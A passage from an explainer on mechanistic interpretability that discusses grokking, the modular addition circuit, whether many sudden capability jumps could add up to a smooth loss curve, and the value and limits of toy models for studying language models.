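He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, question how much such a model gains from the extra training. They compared transformers before and after grokking and found that both used the same internal path to answer familiar kinds of questions. In their view, grokking fits memorised facts into an existing path rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

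This partly agrees with the results on modular addition, where a useful circuit also exists before test accuracy rises. The reason for the delay differs, because memorisation masks the circuit's output in modular addition, whereas in the two-step task the facts are not yet available to the path. He, Zhang and colleagues also found that, with some choices of training data, a model can reach high accuracy on unseen cases independently of whether it forms a particular path. Finding the path at a checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the model can generalise, and a model may generalise without using that path.

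Even after grokking, the circuit had only limited success with newly added knowledge. Modular addition can't test this with the same modulus, because all 113 numbers appear during training. Perfect test accuracy shows that the network can combine familiar numbers in new pairs, but it doesn't show whether the network could use a new symbol after learning a few facts about it.

### Can many sudden changes make a smooth curve?

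Nanda speculated in 2022 that sudden changes are common in language models but hard to see in the overall loss, because a model contains many circuits and each may form quickly but at a different time. For example, if 1,000 abilities each lower the loss by 0.002, the loss falls by 2 in total, but each drop is too small to see.

He also suggested that a circuit might form suddenly because each part is of little use until the others work, so training improves each part slowly at first. Suppose an ability depends on the product of two weights, u × v, and the gradient on each is proportional to the other. If both start at 0.01 and grow in this way until they reach 1, both are at 0.1 halfway through that time, and their product is only 0.01. So 99% of the ability appears in the second half, even though the weights grow smoothly throughout.

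A smooth loss curve can't confirm the conjecture, because the curve would also be smooth if every ability improved gradually, so researchers have to measure each ability separately. In Nanda's small experiments, a network that learned several unrelated rules showed a separate sudden change for each, much like the drops in loss for each digit in five-digit addition. These tasks are artificial, though, and he chose them to study such changes.

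The best supporting evidence from language models comes from checkpoints where a component changes quickly but the overall loss does not. Induction heads produce a small bump in the loss curve, probably because they help predict so many texts. The head that suppresses repeated names in Pythia-160M also formed quickly, but without a comparable change in the loss.

Fu and colleagues found a counterexample, a useful structure in a language model that developed gradually. As their transformer trained on ordinary text, the spikes in its number embeddings grew smoothly, and so did the classifier's ability to predict remainders from those embeddings. The conjecture could still be true of circuits that use these embeddings, since a representation can grow gradually long before another part of the model learns to use it. The classifier's score also averages over many numbers, so it could hide sudden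 changes for individual ones.

A stronger test would measure a large sample of narrow abilities, chosen in advance, at closely spaced checkpoints. Choosing only abilities that are known to jump would make sudden changes look universal. The test would also need a smooth score, such as the probability of the right answer, instead of accuracy.

### What can a toy model teach us?

Nanda considers the main value of the modular addition study to be its proof that people can recover an algorithm from a trained network's weights. Before researchers had reverse-engineered any trained network in such detail, it was reasonable to doubt this. One toy model is enough to show that it is possible, even if that model is unusually easy to analyze.

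Toy models also give researchers specific hypotheses to test in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a clock in language models because Nanda and colleagues had described one in a small network. Feucht and colleagues could test whether Llama adds months modulo 12 because work on the small network had suggested what to look for. The prediction was wrong, but by testing it they found the adder that Llama uses.

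Researchers can test their tools on a modular addition network because they know its algorithm, which is rarely true of language models. If a tool can't find the wave circuit in a network known to have one, its failure to find a circuit in a language model means little. A tool that reports structure even in mere number counts, as a Fourier transform does, needs a further test before researchers rely on it.

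The main objection to generalizing from modular addition is that the conditions that make the network easy to study may also produce its most striking results. The network has one task, which a single circuit can solve. It trains on the same small dataset thousands of times under strong weight decay, and the gap between training and test performance disappears with more data. Because modular addition is periodic, waves are a natural solution. These conditions are poorly suited to studying how ordinary language models learn. Replicating the results with more seeds or another prime doesn't answer the objection, because the new networks share these conditions.

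Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They say their progress measures are specific to small networks on one algorithmic task, and that larger models will probably require automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task. Nanda has since written that he is proud of the work but thinks people often overrate it. He thinks people are too interested in the particular algorithm and in the explanation of grokking, and he says some details of even this network remain unexplained.

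The objection applies more to the specific results than to the method. Researchers can compare checkpoints and test components by intervention whichever waves a model uses, and whether or not it groks. A tool that works on a toy model may still fail on a language model, where many circuits operate at once. But if it fails on a small model where the answer is known, that is a good reason to fix it before using it on a larger one.
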